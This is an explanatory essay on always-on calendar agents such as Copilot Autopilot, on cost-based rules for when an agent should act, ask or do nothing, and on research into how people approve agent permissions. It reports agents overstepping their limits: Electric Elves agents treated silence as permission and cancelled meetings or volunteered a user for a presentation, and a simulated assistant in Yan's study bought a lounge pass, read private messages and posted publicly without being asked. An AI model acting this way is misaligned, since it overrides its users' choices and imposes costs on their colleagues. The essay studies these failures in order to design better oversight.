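Microsoft moved towards goals in 2026 with always-on agents it calls Autopilots. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Scout agent opens a new category of always-on Autopilots* describes the first, Scout, which keeps working on a task after the user has moved on. Microsoft then built an agent named Autopilot into Copilot. Millward (2026) reported in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* that it was due to enter private preview at the end of September. It began reaching Frontier customers on 17 November, according to Spataro's *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026), so few people have used it so far.

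The user gives her Autopilot a name and a goal. Quickenden (2026), in *Copilot Autopilot is coming…*, suggests the goal "Keep me on top of the things that need my attention this week". He contrasts this ongoing responsibility with a request in Copilot's chat and with a task handed to Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft agent. Cowork asks the user to approve each action, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026).

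Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) describes an agent that studies the user's commitments, the people she works with and her work patterns, and then proposes a plan. Once she approves the plan, Autopilot starts work and asks her about "only the decisions that need" her. In one example, it fills in an expense claim but checks with the user before submitting it. In another, it books a group call after someone mentions the call in a Teams conversation.

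Suppose the product manager gives the agent the goal "Make sure I finish the contracts by Friday". It could reasonably block out her afternoons, set a status or decline the budget meeting. Microsoft's launch examples don't include declining meetings or changing statuses, but her goal doesn't rule them out. If she had set a rule about meetings instead, she would at least know that the agent might affect her meetings. A goal also requires the agent to judge which decisions need her, which determines how often she gets a say.

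Her employer's administrators can also decide whether Autopilot's actions are approved automatically, so two employees with the same goal could have different amounts of control over their own calendars.

### Has the user really decided?

A user who gives Copilot the rule "Always accept meetings from my manager" has made a decision about her own time. If she had wanted it to ask about each meeting, she could have left the rule out. An agent that keeps asking ignores her instruction and uses up the attention she was trying to save.

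A standing instruction can also help the people who invite the product manager to meetings. Busy people leave invitations unanswered, and the organiser has to guess who will come. In its January notice, Microsoft listed resolving these invitations as one benefit of Calendar Instructions. If David needs to know by noon whether she can attend a meeting, the agent can apply her rule and reply to him while she is on a plane.

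The first objection is that people may turn on such a feature with little thought. In the same notice, Microsoft expected most users to discover it through an introduction in Outlook. Koskela turned it on from a small pop-up, which he clicked "without a second thought" because he expected the feature to be well designed and easy to turn off. He then struggled to find and stop it. He did make a choice, but such a quick choice is weak evidence of what he would want when his manager claimed a free hour in November.

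Even a careful decision can become out of date. Microsoft's January example let the user accept meetings from a named person, while its later example refers to "my manager". If the product manager moves to another team, a rule that names David will keep accepting his meetings even though she no longer works for him. A rule about "my manager" may apply to her new manager, and she doesn't know that this person tends to book calls at short notice. Neither result is clearly right, and she probably won't remember the rule during a busy week in a new job.

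Instructions in ordinary language can be ambiguous. In Microsoft's sample instruction about large meetings, the model has to determine how many people make a meeting "large" and who belongs to "my leadership team". People can follow such phrases because they share a workplace and can ask when unsure. A model may interpret them consistently for months, but that interpretation could change when Microsoft replaces the model. Spataro writes that Copilot's automatic setting already picks different models for different tasks. If Microsoft does the same for Calendar Instructions, the meaning of the product manager's rule could change even if she doesn't edit it.

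I think the user's decision justifies the acts she could reasonably have pictured when she made it, such as removing cancelled meetings and accepting the Tuesday catch-up. It gives much less support for declining a meeting because a model classified it as unimportant.

### Expiry dates, trial runs and previews

An expiry date would keep a forgotten rule from running indefinitely. Microsoft's guide explains how to update or delete an instruction but doesn't mention a way to make one expire. A user could try writing "until 31 March" into the rule, but she would have to check in April whether Copilot had stopped applying it.

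Permissions that expire by themselves exist elsewhere. In September, Microsoft (2026) listed a feature in development for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, that lets a user approve an action once, approve it for the session or deny it. Approval for a session ends without anyone having to remember to revoke it. But sessions are too short for calendar rules, which are most useful when the user is away.

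Copilot stops automatically rescheduling an event after moving it five times, because Microsoft reasons that the event is probably not a priority. Calendar rules could have a similar limit. If the product manager has withdrawn from three meetings that Copilot accepted for her, Copilot should suspend the rule and ask whether she still wants it.

A fixed expiry date is cruder. If the rule expires without a notice, David's invitations will sit unanswered while the product manager assumes that Copilot is dealing with them. If Copilot sends a reminder with a "Renew" button, she may click it as quickly as Koskela clicked his pop-up. The reminder would be more useful if it showed what the rule had done, for example that it had accepted 31 meetings in three months and she had later withdrawn from six. A change of manager would also be a better time to ask than an arbitrary date. Rules such as "Always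 remove cancelled meetings" hardly need to expire.

In a trial run, the agent would suggest an answer to each invitation for a few weeks but leave the user to send it. Cloudscout's *Outlook* (2025) describes a similar feature planned by Microsoft, in which Copilot suggests how to answer invitations based on the meeting's importance and the user's availability and working hours. If Ruth often sends invitations, a trial would quickly show the product manager that Copilot overlooks them.

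A trial is likely to miss rare cases. If one invitation in fifty would expose a fault in the rule, and the trial covers twenty invitations, the chance of seeing no such case is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 percent. The user also behaves differently during a trial. She would notice the school play because she was still reading every invitation, and might conclude that the arrangement worked well without realizing that it depended on her checking.

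Before saving the rule, Copilot could show her which of last month's invitations it would have accepted and where its answers differ from hers. This takes a minute instead of several weeks and covers more cases. The preview has to use the calendar as it stood when each invitation arrived, because the meetings she accepted now fill times that were free then. It also can't reveal problems that haven't come up yet, such as those caused by a new manager.

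The confirmation screen could also show the product manager the conditions Copilot had derived from her sentence, instead of asking her to approve the sentence itself. It would list three: the meeting is organised by David, it falls between 9:00 and 17:30, and no event marks her as busy or tentative at that time. She would see at once that Ruth was missing. This is the easiest remedy for vague language, and it would also give her a record to compare against if a later model applied the rule differently.

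A delay might keep her from missing the school play, though neither kind of preview would. If Copilot told her what it was about to do and waited an hour before accepting, she could stop it, provided she saw the message. Koskela complained that Copilot gave him no such chance.

For a goal, the plan that Autopilot proposes may be the only preview available, because nobody can test "Make sure I finish the contracts by Friday" against last month's invitations. The product manager learns almost nothing from a plan that includes "manage calendar conflicts". If the plan instead includes "decline internal meetings on Thursday afternoon", she can see that she would miss the budget meeting and cross that line out.

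## When an agent should ask first

Plans and standing instructions leave gaps, so the product manager will eventually receive an invitation that none of her rules mentions, or that a rule covers only if read loosely. Her agent can then act on its best guess, ask her, or leave the invitation alone. Researchers who built calendar agents in the 1990s and early 2000s faced the same choice. One group let its agents make that choice for the group's own meetings, and some of the results were embarrassing.

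### Two thresholds for a meeting scheduler

In *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (1992), Kozierok and Maes of the MIT Media Lab described an agent that learned to answer invitations by watching its user. It stored each invitation with the user's response and 32 details, including her other meetings that day and week. When a new invitation arrived, the agent found the five most similar past invitations and predicted her response from how she had answered them, giving more weight to the closest matches.

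The agent also calculated its confidence in the prediction:

confidence = (1 − (d₁ ÷ n₁) ÷ (d₂ ÷ n₂)) × (n ÷ 5)

Here d₁ is the distance to the most similar invitation that received the predicted response, and d₂ is the distance to the most similar one that received a different response. A smaller distance means a closer match. Of the five invitations, n are similar enough to count. Of those, n₁ received the predicted response and n₂ received a different one.

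Suppose the product manager accepted four of the five invitations and declined the other. The closest invitation she accepted is at distance 2, and the one she declined is at distance 6. The agent predicts that she will accept, with a confidence of (1 − 0.5 ÷ 6) × 1, or about 0.92.

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes an agent that chooses whether to act by comparing its confidence with two thresholds, "tell-me" and "do-it". Below the tell-me threshold, the agent makes no suggestion. Between the two, it suggests a response. Above the do-it threshold, it responds without asking and adds the response to a report that the user can read at any time. The user sets both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so she can require more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse. In the meeting scheduler, she can also let the agent act alone only on meetings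 at least a certain time away, which gives her time to catch a mistake.

Maes and Kozierok intended users to hand over control gradually. They took seriously a warning from Ben Shneiderman, a critic of such agents, that people would feel they had lost control if an agent was sophisticated and independent from the first day. Maes still thought people would have to delegate. *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on her 1994 article about such software, quotes her argument that untrained users could not keep starting every task and monitoring every event themselves.

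Kozierok and Maes tested the scheduler on simulated data for eight people: a professor, her director and six students. The agents made fewer mistakes as they saw more meetings, and their confidence stayed low when they were wrong. This was an easy test, because the researchers derived each simulated person's responses from a set of habits they had assigned, with no one-off reasons to decline a meeting, such as a school play.

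The confidence figure measures how closely an invitation resembles earlier ones, so 0.92 doesn't mean that the agent is right 92 times out of 100. It also doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake would do. More data would not fix either problem. The user has to allow for both when she picks a threshold, and she has little basis for choosing between 0.8 and 0.95 for declining meetings. Kozierok and Maes planned to help by showing users graphs of the agent's past predictions.

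### LookOut weighed the costs

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that explicitly weighed the downsides of its choices. When a user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. Horvitz's team had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

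LookOut then assigned a value between 0 and 1 to each possible outcome: helping when the user wanted help, helping when she didn't, and doing nothing in either case. It also assigned values to asking her first. It weighted the values by the probability that she wanted help and compared the totals for each option. Asking is usually better than giving unwanted help but worse than giving wanted help without asking, so it has the highest total in a middle range of probabilities. LookOut did nothing at low probabilities, asked at middling ones and acted at high ones.

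The boundaries depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, unwanted help does more harm, so the program needs stronger evidence before it acts. If she is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, and the program can act on weaker evidence. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two boundaries directly.

Two of Horvitz's design choices would suit today's agents. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email meant, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommended "doing less" correctly over making a precise guess that might be wrong. And when LookOut asked a question and received no answer, it apologised and disappeared without making an appointment.

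Mistakes did little harm in LookOut because it showed the user a draft appointment, which she could correct before saving. An agent that declines an invitation without asking sends its guess to someone else before the user can correct it.

### What went wrong in Electric Elves

Electric Elves did affect other people. It ran day and night from June 2000 at the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California, where nine people each had an agent called Friday. The agent tracked its user's location through her calendar, computer activity and a GPS device. If she seemed likely to miss a meeting, it messaged her phone or handheld computer to ask whether to delay the meeting, cancel it or let it go ahead without her. It could also decide without asking.

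*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) reported that agents monitored 1,128 meetings. The agents rescheduled 230 of them automatically, and people rescheduled another 55 by hand. Group members sent each other few emails about running late and spent less time waiting in meeting rooms. These are benefits, but the counts don't show how many of the 230 automatic changes the users would have chosen.

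The first version of Friday learned from examples. Whenever it faced a decision, it asked its user what to do and whether she wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. From her answers it built two sets of rules, one for what to do and one for when to ask. The second set caused an unexpected problem. If a rule required Friday to ask and the user didn't reply, Friday waited indefinitely, while her colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether she was coming.

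The designers therefore gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday acted by itself. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe four of the failures that followed:

- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had drawn too broad a rule from its examples.
- Pynadath's agent asked him about the group's weekly research meeting, ran out of time and wrongly cancelled it.
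- Another agent delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, again after the time limit had passed.

In the second and fourth cases, the agent correctly recognised that it should ask. When its user didn't reply within the time limit, it treated his silence as permission, although he might have been driving. The third agent correctly applied a rule it had learned. A five-minute delay was reasonable for a user who was nearly there, but the rule didn't account for the number of delays or for the other people waiting, for whom a single one-hour delay would have been better.

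The designers replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a planned sequence of steps. In their notation, the policy that had failed was H(5)A, which gives the human five minutes to decide and then lets the agent decide. The new sequences could include a step D that allowed more time, usually by postponing the meeting. To compare sequences, Friday estimated how good a decision the user or the agent would make, how likely the user was to reply by a given moment, how much the wait would inconvenience the group, and how disruptive the postponement would be. It used a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing a series of actions when their results are uncertain.

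Under one resulting policy, Friday asks the user what to do if she hasn't arrived five minutes before a meeting. It keeps waiting when the meeting is due to start, then five minutes later postpones it by 15 minutes. A postponement annoys people, but much less than a wrongly cancelled meeting, and it gives the user another chance to answer.

Users had also asked for a way to overrule these calculations, so the designers let them forbid particular actions or require others. The designers reported that the new agents made sensible decisions over several months. Even then, Chalupsky and colleagues listed accepting meeting invitations among the decisions that the agents did not yet make alone. Copilot's Calendar Instructions now accept invitations on their own after two minutes of setup.

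### A rule for choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing

The trade-off in these systems fits into a short calculation. Let p be the probability that the user wants a particular change. Let w be the cost of making the change when she doesn't want it, m the cost of missing a change she does want, and a the cost of asking her. Correct choices cost nothing. On average:

- Acting costs (1 − p)w, because the agent is wrong with probability 1 − p.
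- Doing nothing costs pm, because the user wanted the change with probability p.
- Asking costs a, provided that she answers correctly and in time.

The agent should choose the option with the lowest expected harm. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above a/m, and acting is better than asking when p is above 1 − a/w, so the agent should ask when p is between those two values. This range exists only if a is smaller than wm/(w + m). If it doesn't exist, the agent should act when p is above w/(w + m) and otherwise do nothing.

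*Value of Information* (2026) applies the principle behind LookOut's method to current AI agents that can choose among many questions. The agent estimates how much each answer would improve its decision and asks only if the improvement outweighs the interruption.

The following costs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. One unit is the nuisance of answering one question.

The agent considers putting a memo emoji beside the product manager's name in Slack. A wrong emoji is slightly embarrassing (w = 2), and a missing one hardly matters (m = 1). Interrupting her with a question is as bad as a missing emoji (also 1), so asking is never better than doing nothing. The agent should set the emoji if p is above 2/3 and otherwise do nothing.

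**Declining a meeting.** A wrongly declined meeting could make her miss a decision or offend a client (w = 40). If the agent leaves an unwanted invitation alone, she has to decline it herself (m = 2). With a = 1, the agent should ask when p is between 0.5 and 0.975. Even at p = 0.9, the average harm from declining is 4, four times that from asking.

An agent is deciding whether to mark a user's afternoon as busy. A wrong block would discourage people who need her from contacting her (w = 8), and a missing one would expose her to interruptions (m = 2). If the burden of asking is a = 1, the agent should ask when the probability p that she wants the block is between 0.5 and 0.875.

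The agent could also add the busy block and send her a notice with an "Undo" button. Suppose she catches 90 percent of the wrong blocks this way, and undoing each one counts as a loss of 1. The average loss from a wrong block falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7. Asking is now never the best option, and the agent should act when p is above about 0.46. It may therefore add a block that she probably doesn't want, because removing a wrong block is easier for her than noticing that a useful one is missing.

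| Change | w | m | a | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack emoji | 2 | 1 | 1 | p below 0.67 | never | p above 0.67 |
| Busy block | 8 | 2 | 1 | p below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.875 | p above 0.875 |
| Busy block with notice and undo | 1.7 | 2 | 1 | p below 0.46 | never | p above 0.46 |
| Declining a meeting | 40 | 2 | 1 | p below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.975 | p above 0.975 |

An undo button also lets the agent learn from the user's corrections. If the product manager removes a block, the agent learns that she didn't want it, without having to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes what the agent learns from such corrections in the value of acting.

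The result for the busy block depends heavily on her catching 90 percent of the mistakes, though. If she catches only half, w is 4.5, and the agent should again ask when p is between 0.5 and about 0.78. She also has to spend time reading notices, including those about blocks she wanted.

Notices help much less with declined meetings. Suppose she catches half of the wrongly declined ones, and correcting each one costs 5 because she has to write to the organiser and may have lost her place. The average cost of a mistake falls from 40 to 22.5, but p must still be above about 0.956 for the agent to act alone. Reversibility therefore matters a great deal in deciding when to ask. It is a matter of degree, and depends on whether the user will notice the mistake in time as well as on whether the software has an undo function.

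### The cost of a question

How much a question disrupts the user also varies. If the product manager is presenting to a client, the disruption might be rated 5, which would make asking about an invitation worse than leaving it unanswered. If the meeting is next week, though, the agent can wait until she has finished presenting. LookOut's designers measured how long people spent reading a message before they wanted help with it, and found that the delay should be longer for longer messages, up to a point.

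One question can also settle many later decisions. Asking about a single emoji is a waste of time. But if the agent asks, "Should I always show this emoji when you're reviewing contracts?", and the answer covers the next ten reviews, the burden of asking falls to about 0.1 per decision, and the question is worth asking when p is between 0.1 and 0.95. The best time to ask about a trivial change is therefore when the user can turn her answer into a standing instruction clear enough for her to foresee what it will do.

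Sometimes the agent can find the answer without asking the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that can search for missing information before asking a busy person. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of searches have failed. That number rises with the penalty for submitting a question. In one example, the agent asks at once when the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search when it is 3, after three when it is 8 and after six when it is 60.

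For the product manager, a search might mean checking whether an earlier email explains the budget meeting. But an agent can only search what it has permission to read, so a user who follows the advice to give it narrow access will have to answer more questions, though she may well prefer that. The calculation should count the loss of privacy against searching, or it will favour agents that read everything.

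### When the user doesn't answer, or answers carelessly

The calculation so far assumes that the product manager answers every question correctly and in time. Electric Elves failed largely because people didn't do this. Suppose the agent estimates an 80 percent chance that she wants to decline a meeting. The expected loss is 1.6 if it does nothing, 8 if it declines and 1 if it asks, so it asks.

Suppose she answers only half of such questions before the deadline. If the agent leaves the invitation alone when she doesn't reply, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.8, slightly more than the 1.6 from leaving it alone without asking. If the agent declines the meeting when she doesn't reply, the expected loss is 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5. Roughly this policy led to the cancellation of Pynadath's research meeting. If the agent can instead reply "tentative", at a loss of 0.5, and hold the question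 until she is free, the total is 1.25, and asking is worthwhile again. A tentative reply serves the same purpose as the 15-minute postponement in the later version of Electric Elves.

An agent should therefore decide before it asks what it will do if the user doesn't answer. The default should be the option that does the least harm if it's wrong. For invitations, this is usually a tentative reply or no reply.

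Careless answers can make asking useless. Suppose she is in a hurry, so one in five of her answers is wrong. After she clicks "Yes, decline", the probability that she really wants to decline rises from 80 percent to about 94 percent. The expected loss from declining is still 40 × 0.059, or about 2.4, while the expected loss from leaving the invitation alone is about 1.9. The agent should therefore leave it alone whichever button she clicks.

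*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a general version of this for agents that can check a remembered fact before acting on it. An imperfect check is worth making only when the harm from a mistake falls within a middle range. Below that range the agent can act without checking, and above it no result from the check could make acting safe enough. An approval step for a very harmful change therefore has to be better than a button that a distracted person can press by habit. The agent could name the meeting, the organiser and the consequence, or ask again at a quieter time.

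### Four weaknesses in the calculation

The agent may estimate p badly. Suppose it believes that p is 0.98 when the true figure is 0.9. It will decline the meeting because it expects a loss of 0.8, compared with a loss of 1 from asking, but the average loss from declining is actually 4. Setting the emoji without asking would still be the best choice even if the true figure were 0.7.

The agent can test its estimates against what the user later confirms, though this takes longer for changes that do more harm. To be 95 percent confident that its error rate for busy blocks is below 12.5 percent, an agent would need 23 correct blocks in a row. For declined meetings, where the limit is 2.5 percent, it would need 119 correct refusals in a row. It should count only cases the user has confirmed, because she may not have noticed the others. Until it has such a record, it should ask before declining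 a meeting, however sure the model seems.

The record also has to be the agent's own. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that can either act on its own diagnosis of a fault or ask a person first. In its example, a robot that diagnoses correctly 40 percent of the time has an expected loss of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80 percent, the expected losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. Whether another system could have diagnosed the fault better doesn't affect the choice. By the same reasoning, if a company replaces the model behind a calendar agent, the old model's 119 correct refusals are weak evidence of the new model's reliability.

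**Other people bear some of the harm.** The agent that delayed a meeting almost 50 times had learned from its own user, and each delay probably suited him. If w includes only harm to the user, an agent will shift inconvenience from the user to their colleagues whenever it can.

The calculation can include harm to colleagues, as the later version of Electric Elves did. That harm should be counted for all three options, because colleagues also suffer when an agent leaves an invitation unanswered or keeps them waiting while it asks. Counting it may make an agent act sooner. If six people need to know by noon whether the product manager is coming, an unanswered question inconveniences them more than her. But an agent usually knows much less about the organiser's plans than about its user's, so any estimate of harm to colleagues will be rough. Asking the product manager doesn't solve this, because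 she can say whether she wants to miss the budget meeting but may not know that the organiser moved it twice so that she could attend.

**Nobody can undo what colleagues have already seen.** A user can replace the Slack status "At the fertility clinic until 3" in seconds, but colleagues who read it will still know. The 90 percent figure for undone mistakes makes sense for a busy block that nobody has looked at yet, but it doesn't apply to a status that reveals a secret.

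The calculation can account for this if w measures the harm that remains after the correction. Suppose w is 200 for revealing the appointment, while the harm of a missing status is still 1. Asking is then never better than doing nothing, as with the emoji, and the agent should write the status only if p is above 0.995, which in practice means never. It could instead write "Busy until 3", which tells colleagues nearly everything they need and has a w of about 2. This applies Horvitz's preference for doing less to privacy. A short delay before the agent publishes a busy block or a reply would also keep the change fully reversible during that time.

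A person may have a right to be asked. Suppose the product manager has told her agent never to decline a meeting with her own team without checking. The agent should then ask even if it is 99 percent sure that she would want to skip one, and even though the calculation favors declining, with an expected harm of 0.4 versus 1 for asking. She has already decided who gets to make that choice, and she doesn't have to justify her decision for each invitation.

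An agent should settle permission before calculating anything. Increasing w to include the user's annoyance at not being asked also gives the right answer here, but it protects her right to be asked only weakly, because a large enough benefit to someone else would still outweigh her annoyance. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) keeps a user's authorisation separate from the agent's beliefs about what would help her. The agent may become more confident that she would approve, but only a verified act of consent or revocation changes what she has authorised. Electric Elves did something similar when it let users forbid particular actions. The agent then uses the cost calculation only to choose among permitted actions.

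The right to be asked first belongs to the user, so she can give it up by giving a standing instruction such as "Always remove cancelled meetings".

### Levels of autonomy and the AgenticOS rule

Current proposals mostly avoid estimating costs. They sort agents or actions into categories, which users and companies can understand and check more easily.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the user plays. They argue that developers can choose a level independently of how capable the agent is, so even an excellent agent could ask before every action. Suppose the agent thinks the product manager should miss the budget meeting:

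1. As an operator, she declines it herself. The agent may suggest this or draft the apology when she asks.
2. As a collaborator, she shares the work with the agent and can rewrite its reply or take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, she tells the agent what matters to her this week, and it does most of the work.
4. As an approver, she confirms the refusal if it counts as consequential or if she has said in advance that she wants to approve refusals.
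5. As an observer, she finds the refusal in an activity log. Her only control over the agent is an emergency off switch.

A busy person will probably want close to level 4 for her calendar. At the lower levels she still does much of the work, and at level 5 she couldn't tell the agent it had misjudged a meeting. But level 4 doesn't specify which actions are "consequential", and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have trouble identifying them. They also worry that users will stop paying attention and approve whatever appears.

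For actions that affect other people, a standing instruction is safer than level 4 because it doesn't let the agent do things the user didn't foresee without asking. With Calendar Instructions, the user lists what Copilot may do without asking, so it leaves an unforeseen kind of invitation alone. At level 4, the user lists what the agent must ask about, so it goes ahead with anything unforeseen unless it recognises the danger itself.

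*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an operating system in which agents must declare what they intend to do. Under its proposed rule, an agent may carry out an action alone if it is low-risk, reversible and auditable, meaning that a record lets someone check it later. A person must explicitly confirm any action that is high-risk or irreversible or that makes a real-world commitment. The record also includes the confirmation, the name of the person who gave it and what it covered. AgenticOS is a conceptual design, so there is no evidence yet of how the rule works in an office.

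Applied to the four kinds of change, the two proposals give these results:

| Change | Level 4 of Feng and colleagues | Rule of Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The agent sets it, unless the user has asked to approve statuses | The agent may set it if the wording reveals nothing private and a log records the change |
| Busy block | The agent adds it, unless the user has asked to approve blocks | The agent may add it if the block doesn't decline invitations |
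| Acceptance | The agent asks if it considers the meeting consequential | The user must confirm, because accepting is a commitment |
| Decline | The agent asks if it considers the refusal consequential | The user must confirm, because the organiser may act on the refusal before anyone can reverse it |

The "auditable" condition is useful because a Slack status doesn't show who wrote it. If an agent keeps no log, its status change fails that condition, even when the status is harmless. The rule then doesn't allow the agent to act alone, but it doesn't require confirmation either if the change is low-risk, reversible and free of commitments. The cautious reading is that the agent should ask.

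A plain busy block is easy to remove. A focus-time event in Google Calendar can look almost the same to the user, but it may also decline invitations. An agent that classifies actions by name would treat both as calendar entries, but it should classify the focus-time event by its most serious effect, which is declining meetings.

Accepting invitations fits the AgenticOS rule least well. The agent may accept a half-hour catch-up with David without asking the product manager, because accepting is low-risk, she can withdraw later, and her calendar keeps a record. But accepting is also a commitment, which she must confirm. The requirement to confirm presumably takes priority, and Zhao and colleagues give sending emails as an example of an action that needs confirmation, which suggests that they would treat replies to invitations the same way. They also describe confirmation as a check on the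 current operation, so a rule that she approved in October wouldn't count, and she would have to confirm every catch-up.

That is too strict. Suppose the loss from a wrong acceptance is 10, because she has to withdraw and David has to find another time. With m = 2 and a = 1, the agent should ask when p is between 0.5 and 0.9. For an ordinary catch-up with David on a free morning, p might be 0.99, and the expected loss from asking would be ten times that from accepting. For the customer call at 19:00, p might be 0.6, so the agent should ask. The AgenticOS rule treats these two invitations alike because it depends only on the kind of action. Feng and colleagues' fourth level could separate them only if the agent recognises what makes the evening call different.

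The strict rule makes more sense for an agent the product manager connected yesterday. It has no record to estimate p from, and she doesn't yet know how it interprets her instructions. From the start, it could set plain statuses and add busy blocks, notifying her each time, but ask before accepting or refusing any meeting. After a few weeks of correct suggestions, she could let it accept David's daytime catch-ups without asking. It should keep asking before refusals for much longer, because she will rarely see enough of them to know that it is right 97.5 percent of the time.

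## How well people grant and withhold permission

An agent that asks before declining a meeting protects its user only if the user reads the question and answers as they intend. Research from 2026 suggests that people often fail to do this, even minutes after telling a researcher how careful they want the agent to be.

### Three ways to supervise an assistant for a day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people protect themselves better by writing rules in advance or by answering requests one at a time. Yan paid US adults from outside the software industry $10 each to take part and analysed the results of 113. Each participant spent about eleven minutes supervising a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport.

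The assistant attempted 18 actions. The user's goals for the day required 11 of them, such as adding a confirmed trip to the calendar and sending an RSVP to a dinner host. The other seven went beyond those goals, which Yan calls overreach. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages and posting publicly that the user was going travelling. Participants did not see how Yan had classified the actions.

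They supervised the assistant in one of three ways:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- 44 people decided on ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach. A model had reviewed the actions beforehand and let the other eight run.
- 35 people first set one rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each they chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". Five actions, including two calendar edits, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

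| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan estimated that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with a model reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time either. All three groups let most of the required actions through, so the groups that blocked more overreach did not do so by refusing everything.

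The rules failed mainly because few of them settled in advance whether the assistant could act. Participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for 10. The assistant then asked them to approve overreaching actions 199 times, and they agreed 133 times, or 67 percent. People who reviewed each action individually approved the same seven actions 40 percent of the time.

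Part of that gap arises because anyone who chose "Never" for a category got no further requests in it, which left the more permissive people to answer them. But selection can't explain the whole difference, because 60 percent of the overreach still went ahead when all 35 rule writers are counted. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions that matched an example they had answered "Never" to before the task. They may have had good reasons once they saw the details, but the experiment can't separate reconsideration from carelessness.

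Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control. Choosing "Ask me first" may feel like dealing with a risk, but it only postpones the decision. A Calendar Instruction such as "Always remove cancelled meetings" makes the decision in advance, so Yan's result is only weak evidence against it. The result gives more reason for caution about rules like "Ask me about anything unusual".

The experiment has several limits. Nobody could lose money or offend a real dinner host. The four categories were broad, and people might have made firmer rules if they could have named a recipient or an amount. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the first round of random assignment. In the original random sample alone, the gap between rule writers and people who approved each action was 25 points, but that sample included only 16 rule writers.

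### The public post nobody asked for

One of the seven overreach actions in Yan's study resembles a status change. Before the task, participants considered an assistant that decides to post a public update they hadn't requested, "to let people know what you're up to". In the evening of the simulated day, the assistant tried to post publicly that the user was going travelling. Colleagues would get much the same information from a Slack status reading "Travelling until Thursday".

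Of the people asked to approve each action, 7 of 34 (21 percent) allowed the post, compared with 13 of 44 (30 percent) with the model reviewer and 15 of 31 (48 percent) among the rule writers who received the request. The other four rule writers had already decided the matter with a rule. Even if all four had chosen "Never", the assistant would have published the post for 43 percent of rule writers, twice the share among people asked to approve each action. The groups are small, so a few different answers would change the percentages a lot.

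In every group, participants approved unrequested changes to their Slack status and calendar availability less often than any other overreach. They were more willing to let the assistant buy the lounge pass or read their private messages than to let it publish news about them. An agent therefore has little reason to assume that a user won't mind a status she didn't ask for.

People might accept an agent changing their Slack status more readily than posting publicly for them, because only colleagues see the status and it can expire. But those colleagues may include a manager who doesn't know about the user's trip. The simulated day included no status changes or declined meetings, so Yan's figures are only a rough guide to how people would respond to either.

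### How programmers decide

Yan's participants used their assistant for the first time that day. Programmers have dealt with permission requests for longer, because coding agents routinely ask before running a command or changing a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

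Participants' decisions depended mostly on how much damage an action could do and whether it fitted the task. Nearly all (98.1 percent) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 81.3 percent were more willing to grant access with clear limits. Two thirds were less willing when a request didn't match the task they had set. About three quarters looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent looked more carefully at unexpected ones. Some 58.9 percent said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

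Fewer than half (47.7 percent) said they read requests carefully, while a third said they skimmed them and a fifth said they approved them by default. One interviewee said that checking everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

A third of participants said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, since participants were judging themselves. When reviewing the agent's reasoning, 42.1 percent sometimes stopped early or skipped the review because they were tired, rushed or had too much to read. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and just test the result.

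People who paid less attention to permission requests didn't always supervise their agents less. More than two thirds of respondents interrupted or redirected an agent while it worked, half checked the result afterwards, and half set limits beforehand. Most paid closer attention when the work was important or risky.

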